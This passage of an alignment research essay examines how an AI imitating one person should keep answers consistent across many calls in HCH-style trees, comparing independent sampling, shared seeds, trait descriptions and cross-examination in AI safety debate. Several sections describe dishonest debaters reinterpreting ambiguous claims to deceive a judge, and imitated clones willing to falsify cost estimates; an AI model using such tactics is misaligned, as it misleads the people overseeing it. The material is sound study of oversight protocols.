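She recommends running g(Ĥ) instead and thinking of it as a collaboration among clones. In each call, the AI samples a set of psychological traits from its beliefs about the human, and a person with those traits answers the question. When g lets each copy consult more copies, g(H) is HCH, and g(Ĥ) is HCH with clones whose personalities differ slightly.

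This is close to Christiano's HCHᴾ, as opposed to P's prediction of HCH. Taylor checked with Christiano and reports that he was optimistic about g(Ĥ) being useful and pessimistic about predictions of HCH that take correlation into account. She doesn't give his reasons. In his post on HCH, Christiano wrote that he didn't know whether HCHᴾ would be as capable as the predictor it runs on, but his intuition was that it probably wouldn't be. The two statements are compatible, since a system can be less capable than its predictor and still be useful.

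In the clone picture, answers within a single call will be consistent because one clone handles the whole call. If a call contains both a and b, the same person answers both and the sum is 1. Contradictions appear when a procedure spreads related questions over several calls, as HCH does with almost everything.

Taylor thinks people should be able to collaborate with clones whose traits differ slightly from their own, and that the differences will be slight if the AI has a lot of information about the person. She finds the arrangement weird but sees no serious difficulty for most uses, though she says she hasn't thought about it much. If the AI assigns 99% probability to a trait, two clones differ on it 2% of the time. At 90% they differ 18% of the time, and at 50% they differ half the time.

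The language models in recent studies would not make good clones. In *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026), GPT-4.1-mini predicted survey answers from text descriptions of the participants in the Twin-2K-500 dataset. It recovered only 10% of the part of an answer that is specific to both the person and the question, compared with 58% for the person's own earlier answer to the same question. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) gave models either a person's writing or their Big Five personality scores. In many configurations, the predictions stayed close to what the model would predict for people in general, even when the average error was low.

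Both studies used older models, and an imitator trained on thousands of Hugh's answers would have far more information about him. But clones made by imitators like those in the studies would probably differ from each other more like members of the public than like Hugh on different days.

### Small errors in a large tree

Even if the clones cooperate, each call can be wrong by up to ε, and the errors add up. A prediction within ε of the correct expert's may give a probability of up to ε to an answer that the expert considers impossible. With ε = 0.01, a tree of 1,000 calls could contain about ten such answers.

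Taylor describes an idea of Christiano's for preventing this. For each possible answer, the system takes the lowest probability that any credible expert gives it, then rescales these probabilities to add up to 1. The aim is to make no answer more than 1 + ε times as likely as the correct expert thinks it is, so that an answer this expert considers impossible gets probability zero.

Over N independent calls, any combination of answers is at most (1 + ε)ᴺ times as likely as it would be if each answer were drawn independently from the correct expert's marginal distribution. With an ε of 0.01 and 1,000 calls, this factor is about 21,000. If ε is 1/N, the factor stays below 2.72 for any N.

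Christiano came to a similar figure in a 2021 comment on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, a post about an imitator that asks for help when plausible models disagree. He wrote that for HCH, ε may have to be as low as 1/N. For 1,000 calls and 100 experts, Taylor's K/ε² would then be 100 million. Although Taylor had reported that Christiano was pessimistic about correlations, Christiano also suggested a possible way out, using predictors that take account of how the human would behave in the rest of the tree, even though the human can't see it. Such predictors would no longer draw their answers independently. Christiano said that he hadn't thought about this in years and asked whether it seemed feasible. The post's author was a little sceptical that an ε larger than about 1/N would do, but didn't follow the suggestion well enough to rule it out.

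### Whether real correlations are simple

Taylor wants a guarantee that holds whatever the experts do. An ordinary learner only has to model the correlations that people actually have, which may be fairly simple. Specifying an arbitrary joint distribution over 100 yes-or-no answers takes 2¹⁰⁰ − 1 numbers, but if five traits explain the answers, with a baseline and one weight per trait for each answer, about 600 numbers are enough.

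Some evidence suggests that correlations between answers can be predicted from the questions alone. *semanticfa* (2026), which presents software for analysing questionnaires from their wording, cites a result from three samples in which similarity of meaning explained 47% to 79% of the variance in these correlations. It also describes a preregistered test by Hommel and Arslan, who trained a language model to predict the correlations and tried it on new questions. After adjustment for sampling error, the predictions correlated 0.59 with the real values for single questions and 0.84 for whole scales. Other results are weaker. *LLMs as survey respondents* (2026) mentions a questionnaire on automated vehicles for which answers generated from similarity of meaning reproduced 40% of the correlations between variables.

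An AI can often guess how the answers to two questions are related even if nobody has answered both. Single-question tests can't show how the answers are related. However, questionnaires often ask about the same thing several times in different words, which makes the correlations between answers unusually easy to predict. The subquestions about a transit plan would overlap much less.

*Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions* (Huang, Li and Shao, 2026) tested whether language models can learn the correlations between answers from complete questionnaires. It compared a model that learned each question separately with a system that also trained on whole sets of answers from the same respondents. One test used a large survey about personal values, with respondents from countries absent from the training data. Both methods had an error of 0.014 on single questions, where zero is a perfect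 match. On combinations of related answers, the error fell from 0.039 with separate sampling to 0.009 with the joint system. In another test with only 1,000 training respondents, the error on combinations fell from 0.042 to 0.022.

This is good evidence that a learner can learn real dependence from a moderate amount of data. It doesn't resolve Taylor's worry about hostile experts, because nothing in the experiment was trying to hide a wrong correlation. The combinations were also small groups of questions about a single value, so the results give little evidence about dependence among a thousand calls.

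Data from other people also help with the problem that there is only one Hugh. If planners who discount construction costs usually discount maintenance costs too, an AI can learn this from a few hundred planners and apply it to Hugh before he has answered either question. This works to the extent that Hugh resembles the others, so it won't reveal a combination of habits peculiar to him.

### Hugh remembers the previous question

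To observe how two fresh copies of Hugh would answer, a researcher would have to ask him question a, return him to the state he was in before he heard it, and then ask b. That is impossible, so all the available data are substitutes. If Hugh answers both questions in one sitting, he remembers the first when he answers the second. If the researcher waits two weeks between questions, Hugh's mood and opinions may have changed.

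Memory can make an imitated person seem more consistent than he is. Suppose Hugh slips 10% of the time, so that two fresh copies would give the same answer to a repeated question 82% of the time. When he is asked twice in one sitting, he remembers his first answer, and his answers match 95% of the time. A learner that treated these answers as coming from separate copies would estimate that he slips only 2.6% of the time. The learner could also overestimate how often a person slips if that person deliberately varies his answers, as some participants in Agranov and Ortoleva's experiment did with their choices.

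Huang and colleagues randomised the order of the questions during training, so their model isn't tied to one order. But the respondents had already answered the survey, so shuffling can't remove the influence of earlier questions on later answers. If researchers asked each respondent the questions in a random order, the effects of particular orders would average out, but every answer after the first would still come from someone who remembered the earlier ones.

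Only the first answer in each sitting is free of this influence, and a single answer contains no information about correlation within the sitting. Researchers could ask Hugh one question a day for a year and treat the 365 answers as coming from separate copies. But they would be measuring Hugh on a random day rather than on one particular Monday, and he might still remember yesterday's question.

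Cohen (2021) analyses imitation when the human demonstrator never resets, even for training. By design, the imitator underestimates the probability of each action and uses the remaining probability to query the demonstrator for help. There is an upper limit on how likely the imitator can make an event that would have been unlikely with the demonstrator acting the whole time. This limit can cover events that depend on many actions because the imitator, like the demonstrator, takes past interactions into account. The result is closer to a guarantee for one long sitting than for isolated copies.

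The observation problem supports Taylor, though it is less serious for stable traits than for momentary ones. Momentary noise is independent across fresh copies, so the AI only has to learn how uncertain traits make the copies' answers correlated. Whether Hugh discounts future spending probably doesn't depend much on what somebody asked him five minutes earlier, so the AI should be able to learn something about it even from imperfect data.

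### Clones with different values

It is harmless to be unsure of Hugh's favourite colour, but the AI may also be unsure how much weight he gives to poor districts when he compares transit plans, or whether he would mislead a client to avoid an argument. Independent draws sample these traits afresh in every call too.

Some differences in values cause the same kind of trouble as the discounting convention did. One clone might decide that the plan should minimise travel times, and another might then score the designs by how many poor districts they reach. A sentence in the question stating the goal could fix that. Differences in honesty or caution are harder to fix, because a clone that cuts corners may also ignore instructions.

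HCH appeals partly because copies of one person share the same aims and have little reason to mislead one another. Christiano hoped that HCHᴾ would stay true to the human's judgment, but only for a suitably prudent and wise human. If the AI isn't sure how prudent Hugh is, some of the copies will be less prudent than he is.

Suppose the AI is 99.9% sure that Hugh would never falsify a cost estimate. In a tree of 1,000 independent calls, there is a 63% chance that at least one clone is willing to do so, and on average there is one such clone. If a single draw set this trait for the whole tree, there would be only a 0.1% chance of any dishonest clones, but all 1,000 would then be dishonest. One dishonest clone at the bottom of the tree might spoil a single figure, while one at the top could change the final answer. A majority vote could often overrule a lone dishonest clone, but not if every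 clone were dishonest. Independent draws could therefore be safer for dangerous traits, if no single clone can do much damage.

Even if the imitator were perfect, copies of Hugh on different days would sometimes disagree about values, just as the participants in Boerstler and colleagues' study sometimes disagreed with themselves. A procedure that required such copies to agree on every moral question would therefore probably fail.

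## The case for one shared draw

The AI may know little about Hugh, but there is only one of him. If he discounts future costs, he does so for both design A and design B. So the AI should settle on one possible Hugh before the first call and have him answer every question in the tree. The calls then follow the distribution of one fixed person and share the same conventions, tastes and values, as they would in a tree of real Hughs.

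Suppose the AI thinks there is a 10% chance that Hugh discounts. In the transit comparison, A is cheaper whether or not he does, so every Hugh the AI considers possible would choose A. But with independent draws, there is a 9% chance (0.1 × 0.9) that the imitator discounts in the call about B's maintenance and not in the call about A's, and the tree then chooses B.

If the AI draws Hugh's traits once from its beliefs about him, and every call answers as that person would, the tree returns each final answer with exactly the probability the AI should assign to the real Hugh's tree returning it. A user can also run the tree several times, drawing a new Hugh each time. If the results differ by more than momentary noise would explain, the answer depends on something the AI doesn't know about Hugh. One drawback is that the AI has to know how Hugh's answers correlate, which Taylor doubts it can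 learn. Another is that the calls no longer make independent errors.

### Decisions that depend on several answers

*From Predictions to Decisions* makes a similar case for joint predictions, using an example about films. A service recommends two films to a new customer and succeeds if she enjoys at least one. She belongs to one of two types, which the service considers equally likely.

| Customer | Film 1 | Film 2 | Film 3 | Film 4 |
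|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | 100% | 0% | 73% | 50% |
| Type 2 | 0% | 100% | 50% | 73% |
| Unknown type | 50% | 50% | 62% | 62% |

Judged one at a time, films 3 and 4 look best. Multiplying the marginals gives an 86% chance that a customer will enjoy at least one of them, compared with 75% for films 1 and 2, so a service that used this method would choose films 3 and 4. But either type of customer is almost certain to enjoy at least one of films 1 and 2, while films 3 and 4 both disappoint her more than 10% of the time. A tree of calls could make the same mistake if it asked separate copies whether Hugh would accept each of four transit plans and then used their answers to shortlist two.

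The same work also proves a guarantee for decisions with rewards between 0 and 1. Let d be the expected Kullback–Leibler divergence, in nats, between the ideal joint prediction and the one a system uses. Choosing the action that looks best under the system's prediction reduces expected reward by at most √(2d). To guarantee a loss below 0.1, d has to be below 0.005. Once d reaches 0.5, the bound gives no useful limit, since no decision can lose more than 1. Independent draws on questions a and b exceed that threshold, because the total correlation between the answers is one bit, or about 0.69 nats.

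In a tree of 1,000 calls, d covers the error in all 1,000 answers together. If every answer contributed equally, a d of 0.005 would allow each an error of 0.000005 nats. So a good joint prediction is enough for a good decision, but in a large tree the joint prediction is good only if the individual answers are predicted very accurately.

Researchers disagree about whether joint predictions deserve separate attention. *From Predictions to Decisions* quotes a 2021 paper by Wang and colleagues, who found that joint scores depend almost entirely on marginal scores and add little new information in practice. Both positions could be right about different problems. Joint predictions matter when several answers share a cause that the data leave uncertain, as with the two types of customer.

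### Storing the first answer

The simplest way to make repeated answers match is to record them. Programmers call this memoization. The program saves a result the first time it computes it and looks it up after that. In ordinary programs this only saves time. Goodman, Mansinghka and colleagues (2012) point out in *Church*, a paper on a programming language for describing random processes, that memoization can change what a random program does. Two flips of a fair coin match half the time, but if the program memoizes the flip, they always match.

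Memoizing a random procedure in Church formally means drawing a value for every possible input at once, although the program only has to compute the values it uses. If the inputs are questions and the values are Hugh's answers, the result is a fixed answer function, which always gives the same answer to the same question but may answer a paraphrase differently.

A programmer can also memoize something the answer depends on, rather than the answer itself. In one example program in *Church*, each object has a memoized class, and its features depend on that class. For Hugh, we could memoize the procedure that determines whether he discounts and leave the procedure that generates his answers unmemoized. All the calls would then share the same discounting convention, with fresh noise in each, as with a fixed person. But someone has to think of the convention in advance and write a procedure for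 it.

Some models need fresh draws. *Probabilistic Programming Concepts* (2013) gives probabilistic grammars as an example. If a grammar memoized its random choice of noun phrase, every noun phrase in a sentence would be the same, as in "the dog bites the dog". One remedy is to give each occurrence a unique identifier, so that the program treats them as different inputs. Doing the same in a tree of calls could cause trouble, because merely numbering the questions would prevent any match in the store.

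Goodman and colleagues also define a memoizer that, on each call, randomly either reuses an earlier value or draws a new one. A parameter a controls how often it draws. When a is 0, it always reuses the first value, and as a grows towards infinity, it stops reusing values. When a is 1, the second call reuses the first answer half the time. If Bob's favourite colour is blue, green or red with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, two independent draws match with probability 0.46, so the first two answers match with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.46 = 73%. We could adjust a until the imitator repeats itself about as often as people do. However, the memoizer uses only the marginal distribution, so it would treat a settled favourite that the AI is unsure about in the same way as a whim.

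### A shared seed

A store has to be accessible to every call, whereas a shared seed lets the calls stay isolated. Each call receives the same random number u between 0 and 1 and computes its answer from it. For example, Bob's favourite colour could be blue if u is below 0.6, green if it is between 0.6 and 0.9, and red otherwise. Every call about his favourite colour then gives the same answer, and across many seeds each colour appears with the correct frequency. Paraphrased questions mostly get the same answer too. If the new wording changes the probabilities to 0.55, 0.35 and 0.1, the two answers differ only when u is between 0.55 and 0.6.

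But a shared seed isn't enough when the questions differ. In the earlier example, the answers to a and b must sum to 1, and each answer is equally likely to be 0 or 1. A natural rule for both calls is to answer 1 when u is below 0.5. If u is 0.3, both calls answer 1 and the sum is 2. If u is 0.8, both answer 0 and the sum is 0. The sum is never 1, so sharing the seed does worse here than independent draws, which are right half the time.

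The sum would always be correct if call b answered 1 when u was at least 0.5. But call b has no basis for reversing the rule, because its input doesn't include question a.

Ordinary wording can cause the same problem. Suppose one call contains the question "Should I discount future costs?" and another contains "Should I add up future costs without discounting?" The imitator gives "yes" a probability of 0.1 for one and 0.9 for the other, and each call returns "yes" when u is below that probability. Both answers are "yes" when u is below 0.1 and "no" when u is 0.9 or more, so they contradict each other 20% of the time, slightly more than the 18% from independent draws.

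The seed has to pick out a possible Hugh, and each call then has to work out what that Hugh would say. In the sum, any u below 0.5 could stand for the Hugh who answers 1 to a and 0 to b. A single number is enough for this, since 100 binary digits can distinguish 2¹⁰⁰ people. It is harder to get isolated calls to translate the number into the same person, and they can do that only if the mapping from seed to answer depends on what the questions mean.

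### Sampling language models with the same noise

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step it gives every possible token a score, which determines the token's probability relative to the others. One way to sample, the Gumbel-max trick, is to add a separate random number from the Gumbel distribution to each score and pick the token with the highest total. This selects each token with exactly the probability the model assigns it. If two texts are generated with the same random numbers, their sampling is coupled, but each text on its own is still an ordinary sample from the model.

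Researchers have developed this mainly to study what a model would have written under different circumstances:

- Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, infer noise that could have produced an existing text. They then use it to generate the text that an altered model would have written with the same luck.
- *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (2025) gives the same noise to two different models, such as a small and a larger version of Llama, so that it can compare them.
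- *Gumbel Machine* (2026) applies the idea to student writing. It records the noise behind a piece of work, changes the target score in the prompt, and replays the noise to get a better or worse version that resembles the original.

Coupling works well when the probabilities are similar. Suppose one wording of a question gives Bob's colours probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and a paraphrase gives them 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. If each answer is a single token, shared Gumbel noise makes the two answers match about 89% of the time, compared with 43% for independent draws. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) describes the underlying property, counterfactual stability. If the first text contains token A, and the new prompt doesn't lower A's odds against token B, the second text will not switch from A to B.

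However, the noise is assigned to each token regardless of what the token means in context. If the calls for questions a and b each output "0" or "1" with equal probability, the shared noise makes them output the same token every time. The sum is then always 0 or 2, as it was with the naive seed.

Longer answers bring another difficulty, because each random number is also tied to a position in the text. Suppose the answer about A's maintenance begins "Maintenance costs 10 million a year" and the answer about B's begins "The maintenance budget is 9 million a year". One may decide whether to discount at its 12th token and the other at its 20th, so the two decisions depend on different random numbers and are as independent as they would be without coupling. The number that affects the decision in one text may only affect the choice between "per" and "each" in the other.

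Even two calls with nearly identical prompts can diverge. If each token matches 99% of the time when all earlier tokens have matched, the two texts will still be identical after 50 tokens with probability 61%, and after 200 tokens with probability 13%. Different wording may express the same conclusion, but once the wording differs, the shared noise does little to keep the conclusions the same. *Gumbel Machine* has a setting that scales how strongly the noise pulls the new text towards the original. This could help with two versions of one essay, but it wouldn't help calls about different subjects adopt the same convention.

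### One description for every call

A written description carries meaning in a way that a random number doesn't. The AI could apply one draw to the whole tree like this:

1. It samples a description of a possible Hugh from its beliefs, for instance "discounts future costs at 3%, cares a lot about poor districts, distrusts optimistic construction budgets".
2. It adds the same description to the question in every call.
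3. Each call samples its answer independently, given the description and the question.

Two calls with opposite questions about discounting should now get consistent answers, because the imitator can work out from the description that one answer is yes and the other is no, without knowing what is in the other calls. The marginals are correct if the AI samples descriptions with the right probabilities and the imitator properly accounts for them.

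Anything the description omits still varies independently between calls. If the description settles four of the five conventions in the earlier example of 100 calls, there is still only a 37% chance that all the calls follow the usual version of the fifth. To cover more, the AI could sample an imaginary interview in which one possible Hugh answers several hundred questions, each answer taking account of the earlier ones, and give the whole transcript to every call. The calls would then share everything they could infer about Hugh from the transcript, including things nobody had thought to list.

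How well this works depends on whether the imitator can use such material. For the Twin-2K-500 participants, text descriptions helped GPT-4.1-mini very little with the part of an answer specific to both the person and the question, though newer models may do better. A model may also turn a description into a caricature, so that a Hugh who cares about poor districts mentions them in every estimate.

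One advantage of a description over a numerical seed is that people can read it. If the sampled Hugh sounds willing to falsify a cost estimate, the user can reject him before running the tree. Rejecting samples deliberately changes the distribution, and it catches only the faults that the description reveals.

### Networks with a random index

Epistemic neural networks build the shared draw into the model as a random index z that stays the same for all the questions. The index works like a trait description, but it is made of numbers that people can't interpret.

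Osband and colleagues' paper on these networks introduces the epinet, a version that needs relatively little compute. They start with an ordinary trained network and add a much smaller one, which receives z and some of the large network's internal features. The small network has a part that learns and a random part that never changes. During training, the learning part adjusts so that the predictions fit the data for every likely z. The predictions become nearly the same for all z where there are plenty of data, but where there are few, the random part still matters and different values of z give different guesses. Keeping z fixed produces a set of guesses that all come from the same version of the network.

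The epinet can learn from one label at a time, without ever receiving a score for a pair of labels. Osband and colleagues prove that in a simple linear problem this training still approaches the ideal joint prediction as z gains more dimensions. In the general case, the link between two unobserved answers comes largely from the random part and from the features of the large network. For example, a given z will tend to push the answers about discounting for construction and discounting for maintenance the same way if the features represent the two questions as similar, but not if they represent them as unrelated. The dependence is therefore easy to obtain, but it is partly the designer's assumption, so it doesn't remove Taylor's worry about correlations that nobody has tested.

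### How researchers test joint predictions

*The Neural Testbed* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) introduces artificial problems for comparing methods. A random neural network assigns one of two labels to points on a plane. Each method trains on up to 1,000 labeled points, then predicts either one new label or ten labels together. The loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from a predictor that knows the network behind the labels, so lower is better, and no method can reach zero with limited data.

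| Method | Loss on one label | Loss on ten labels |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.129 | 1.367 |
| Ensemble of separately trained networks | 0.128 | 1.356 |
| Dropout (switches off random parts of a network) | 0.128 | 1.347 |
| Ensemble with random prior functions | 0.129 | 1.015 |
| Stochastic gradient MCMC (slow, close to exact) | 0.122 | 0.947 |

The methods are almost tied on single labels. On ten labels, an ordinary ensemble is hardly better than one network, but adding a fixed random function to each member cuts the loss by about a quarter. The slow method does best, but it needs orders of magnitude more computation than the others, even on this toy problem.

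The researchers then tested whether better joint predictions lead to better decisions. In each problem, an agent chose repeatedly among 1,000 actions with unknown rewards. At every step, it drew one possible world from its beliefs and took the action that would be best in that world. This procedure, called Thompson sampling, is a kind of shared draw, because one sample determines how the agent rates all 1,000 actions. After 50,000 steps, a prediction method's loss on ten labels correlated strongly with the reward its agent had missed, but its loss on single labels did not correlate significantly.

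On ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, Osband and colleagues compared an epinet with an ensemble of 100 networks. The epinet made better joint predictions with fewer parameters than two of those networks combined, and it barely changed the accuracy on single images. They had to select the test images specially, because it might take a very large number of randomly chosen images to reveal differences that don't show up in single predictions. Subquestions in a tree may be similar, since most pairs have little to do with each other and a shared draw matters mainly for the related pairs.

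These results show that a network can learn to make joint predictions with a reasonable amount of computation. They are weaker evidence about people, because the testbed's labels are independent once the hidden network is fixed, which makes the fixed-person form correct by construction. Hugh's answers may not fit that form as well.

### Consistent answers about one huge object

Computer scientists face a similar problem when a program needs information about a random object that is too large to generate in full. *Local-Access Generators for Basic Random Graph Models* (Biswas, Rubinfeld and Yodpinyanee, 2017) presents generators for random networks of points and links. Each generator creates parts of the network when a program queries them, and all its answers must be consistent with a single network drawn from approximately the right distribution.

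Suppose the points are numbered people and the links are friendships. Somebody asks for person 5's next friend after person 8, and the generator answers "person 20". That answer also means person 5 isn't friends with anyone from 9 to 19, so if somebody later asks for person 12's friends, person 5 can't be among them. Biswas and colleagues track such consequences with a data structure, which gives their generators a memory that isolated calls lack.

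Dong and Mani (2024), in *Random local access for sampling k-SAT solutions*, give an algorithm that returns the value of one variable at a time from a random solution to a logical formula, with no memory of earlier queries. The formula is made up of clauses, each of which requires at least one of k conditions on yes-or-no variables to hold. For example, the clauses "a or b" and "not a or not b" together require exactly one of a and b to be true, which is the rule behind the two-question sum. Their theorem needs a large k, so it doesn't cover this small example. Every query can read the same formula and the same random bits, and the answers all come from a single solution, whatever the order of the queries.

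Dong and Mani mention an earlier algorithm that can sample one variable even faster, but they note that it doesn't automatically give consistent answers when someone samples several. Similarly, an imitator with correct marginals doesn't automatically give consistent answers across separately sampled copies.

Shared random bits can be enough because they fix the outcome of every draw in a long, imagined process that repeatedly redraws each variable given the current values of the others. To find a variable's final value, the algorithm looks at its last draw. In these formulas each variable has nearly even odds, so the bits often settle its value regardless of the others. If they don't, the algorithm works backwards through earlier draws of related variables until it has enough information. Any two queries that need the same earlier draw use the same bits and get the same result. For some variables,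 the algorithm instead isolates a small part of the formula and samples from that.

The shared seed works here because the formula is available to every query and shows how the variables are related. The theorem also requires those relations to be sparse. Ignoring constant factors, a variable may appear in at most 2^(k/400) clauses, which is about 1,000 for k = 4,000. An early algorithm that returned some valid solution, with no guarantee about its probability, allowed about 2^(k/10) clauses per variable. So consistent answers seem easier to give when they don't also need the right marginals. In the easier version, an imitator would choose any one plausible Hugh and stick with him.

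Nobody has a formula for Hugh's answers, so an imitator would have to learn how they constrain each other. In each call, it would also have to work out the relevant constraints without access to the questions in the other calls.

### Putting the seed in the question

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) considered a seed for a related purpose and doubted that AI systems could learn to use it. They describe a way to settle a disagreement about the result of a long simulation. One debater states the result after n/2 steps and after all n steps, and the other says which half contains a mistake. The debaters repeat this on smaller intervals until a human only has to check one step. For a million steps, this takes about 20 rounds.

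The method fails if the simulation is random, because Alice can choose the noise. Suppose a transit line has a 10% chance of breaking down each day, and Alice claims that it broke down on all 30 days of a month. Each breakdown is plausible on its own, so Bob can't point to a single false step, even though the whole sequence has probability 10⁻³⁰.

If the question includes the random seed, the simulation becomes deterministic and Bob can identify the first day on which Alice's account departs from it. But the debaters then have to know what happens under that particular seed, whereas general knowledge would otherwise be enough to predict about three breakdowns a month. They may have to work through every step, especially in a chaotic environment, where a small early change can alter everything that follows. Irving and colleagues therefore thought that realistic agents probably couldn't learn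 the protocol.

They also considered letting an honest debater reject a suspicious history by showing that some measurement changes implausibly over time, but they doubted that such a measurement always exists. Another option was to answer a misleading sample with an equally plausible one that leads to a different conclusion, but a dishonest debater could do the same to a reasonable sample, and they left the problem open.

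Their objection applies most strongly to a seed that fixes every bit of momentary noise in a tree, because predicting the result would require reproducing each call exactly. Prediction is much easier if the seed selects only Hugh's lasting traits. An AI that knows the tree is using a Hugh who discounts future costs can predict that all the cost estimates will be discounted, without knowing how each copy will phrase them.

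## The case for securing consistency by procedure

On the third view, each call still samples its answer independently, and the procedure for asking questions has to prevent or expose contradictions. The AI then doesn't need information about how Hugh's answers correlate, and the calls don't need to be linked by a store or seed. This approach requires extra text, extra calls and, in one version, a very large number of human judgments.

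### Writing the convention into the question

The mistake in the transit comparison would not have happened if call 1 had asked for each design's total cost "without discounting" and calls 2 and 3 had repeated those words to their own helpers. Calls 5 and 7 would then have used the same convention. When call 1 doesn't know which convention to choose, it can first ask a separate call and pass on the answer. All copies then treat discounting the same way, as they would with one shared draw, but here the draw settles only that convention and anyone can read it.

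This works only for choices that somebody notices in advance. The imitator in call 1 never sees a maintenance budget, so it may not think of discounting.

The instructions also take up space. Suppose each copy adds three conventions of 20 words each to the ones it received, and writes them all into its subquestions. A copy five levels below the root then has to read 300 words of instructions before it reaches its own question. If every copy asks three subquestions, the 243 copies at that level together read about 73,000 words of instructions, most of which have nothing to do with their task. A copy could pass on only the relevant conventions, but it would have to guess which ones the copies further down will need.

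Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe running into the same problem with people in *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate* (2020). They organised debates on physics puzzles at OpenAI in 2019, and their rules allowed 250 characters for a claim and its supporting argument. The sentence "Use undiscounted totals over 30 years, in today's prices." takes up 57 characters, so five of that length would not fit. In one debate, the phrase "the displacement due to the iceberg" had at least eight possible readings, because it left three things unclear: whether "the iceberg" included the air bubble inside the ice, whether "displacement" meant the volume below the waterline or the displacement caused by the weight, and whether the displaced substance was water or air.

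The rules let a debater number a piece of text and cite the number later, which saves characters. A tree of calls could likewise keep one numbered list of conventions. But a fresh copy has never seen the list, so it would still have to read every convention it needs.

### Reconciling the answers afterwards

Alternatively, the copies can choose their own conventions and a parent can compare the results. Calls 5 and 7 have different parents, so only call 1 can compare them. Each copy would have to list its assumptions along with its answer, and calls 2 and 3 would have to pass these lists up. In a tree with 81 calls at the bottom, two ten-word assumptions from each would add up to 1,620 words at the top. Parents can merge matching assumptions, so the lists stay short as long as the copies agree. If the copies disagree, the parent has to ask one of the questions again with the convention spelled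 out.

Copies can only report the assumptions they realise they are making. A parent may suspect that call 7's answer discounted future costs without saying so, but any copy it asks will be a fresh one that didn't write that answer. If the parent shows the fresh copy only call 7's question, the copy will make its own choice about discounting, which may be different. The parent therefore has to include call 7's reasoning too, and hope that it shows which choice call 7 made.

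### Cross-examination

In a debate, the possibility that a fresh copy will answer differently can be useful. Barnes told the AI alignment podcast AXRP (2021) that debate is closely related to iterated amplification. Both methods break a hard claim into smaller ones, but in a debate the judge follows the disagreement down a single branch.

In the OpenAI experiments, one debater honestly defended the right answer and the other defended a worse one. The researchers wanted judges to choose correctly more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading. Early debates in free text didn't work reliably, even with smart, motivated judges who spent about an hour on them, because the dishonest debater could dodge questions. The researchers then made the debaters focus on one disputed subclaim at a time, and ambiguity became the main way to cheat. A dishonest debater could make a claim that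 was true in one sense but helped his argument only in another, false sense, and choose which he meant after seeing which part his opponent attacked.

In their simplest example, the dishonest debater claims that there are nine primes up to 20, when there are eight. The dispute narrows to whether there are five primes up to 10 or four. He gets five by counting three up to 5 and two "between 5 and 10". If the honest debater objects that 7 is the only prime between 5 and 10, he replies that he meant to include 5. If she objects that the two ranges overlap and 5 counts twice, he replies that he meant to exclude 5 from the second range.

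Cross-examination lets a debater question a copy of her opponent as he was when he made the claim. She asks what "between 5 and 10" means in terms of <, > and =. The copy doesn't know which objection is coming, so it can't choose the convenient meaning. In the example it answers that the range excludes 5 and includes 10, which makes the claim of two primes false. If it had included 5, she would have attacked the addition instead.

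The question and the answer can each be up to 200 characters long. The questioner may ask about ten times, with a fresh copy each time, and pick one exchange to show the judge. If a dishonest debater's copies chose between the two meanings at random, the chance that all ten would agree is 1 in 512. So he has to either settle on one meaning, and lose on the part of his argument that this meaning makes false, or risk an open contradiction. Cross-examination is easy to arrange with language models because, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues note in their 2023 paper on debate, one can query the same model with the earlier messages of the debate removed from its context.

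The method relies on debaters with an incentive to win. An imitator has no incentive to make its samples agree, so cross-examining imitated Hughs can reveal that they used different conventions, but it won't make them use the same one.

### From PSPACE to NEXP

Complexity theory gives a way to measure how much cross-examination adds. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, however long the computation takes. Irving and colleagues showed that ordinary debate between perfect players can answer any question in PSPACE. It can't answer questions outside PSPACE, because a computer could work out who wins by trying every possible debate one at a time, which takes only enough memory for one transcript.

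A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare describes NEXP as the exponential version of NP. A problem is in NP if every yes answer has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. In NEXP, the proof can be exponentially long and take exponential time to check. The lecture covers team games in which players lack some of their teammates' information, and these games can be as hard as problems in NEXP when the number of moves is polynomial. A debater's copies resemble such a team, since none of them sees what the others have said.

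Barnes and colleagues sketch the argument using a computation of 2ⁿ steps whose intermediate states are too large for the judge to read. The dishonest debater claims a false result. The honest debater wants to keep halving the disputed stretch until one step is left, as in the debate about a long simulation. But her opponent can describe the states only vaguely and then reinterpret the middle one to defend whichever half she attacks.

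With cross-examination, she can ask a copy of her opponent from the start of the debate for any single bit of any state. His copies' most common answers to these questions form a complete, unwritten record of the computation. Since the result is false, the record contains a wrong step, and she steers the debate towards it. If her opponent describes that step as the record does, the judge can see the error, because one step involves few bits. If he changes a bit, she shows the judge what his earlier copy said.

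To reach NEXP, a debater commits to an exponentially long proof in the same way. Suppose Alice claims that a huge logical formula has a solution. Bob picks a clause that he thinks her solution violates and asks a separate copy of her for the value of each variable in it. The judge then checks only that clause.

A formula may have several solutions, though. If it requires exactly one of a and b to be true, and each copy of Alice picks a solution at random, the copies' values for a and b will violate the formula half the time, like the separate calls in Taylor's example. An honest Alice has to give all her copies the same rule for choosing, such as taking the first solution in alphabetical order. Her copies then act as a fixed answer function based on a single solution.

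*Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) applies cross-examination recursively to reduce the judge's work. One debater simulates the judge's computation step by step, the other points to an alleged error, and the judge checks only that step. For any problem that an efficient debate can decide, the judge then needs a number of queries that grows with the logarithm of the input's length.

All these results assume perfect play. The argument about the long computation also requires the honest debater to know how her opponent's copies will answer. Barnes and colleagues assume she does, because the two debaters are copies of one model. But copies that work on opposite sides of a question may spend their time thinking about different things.

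### A game with no equilibrium

The same assumption leads to another problem. A dishonest debater wants his copies to agree with one another, but he doesn't want his opponent, who is also a copy of him, to predict what they will say. Barnes and colleagues think this game has no equilibrium, which would be a pair of strategies from which neither side would gain by switching.

They compare it to two teams of two playing rock-paper-scissors. Suppose that partners can't communicate, and a team loses if its members choose differently while the other team's members match. If both members of a team always choose rock, the other team will choose paper. If they each choose at random instead, they fail to match two thirds of the time. Against a team that always plays rock, they would lose 7 rounds in 9 and win only 1.

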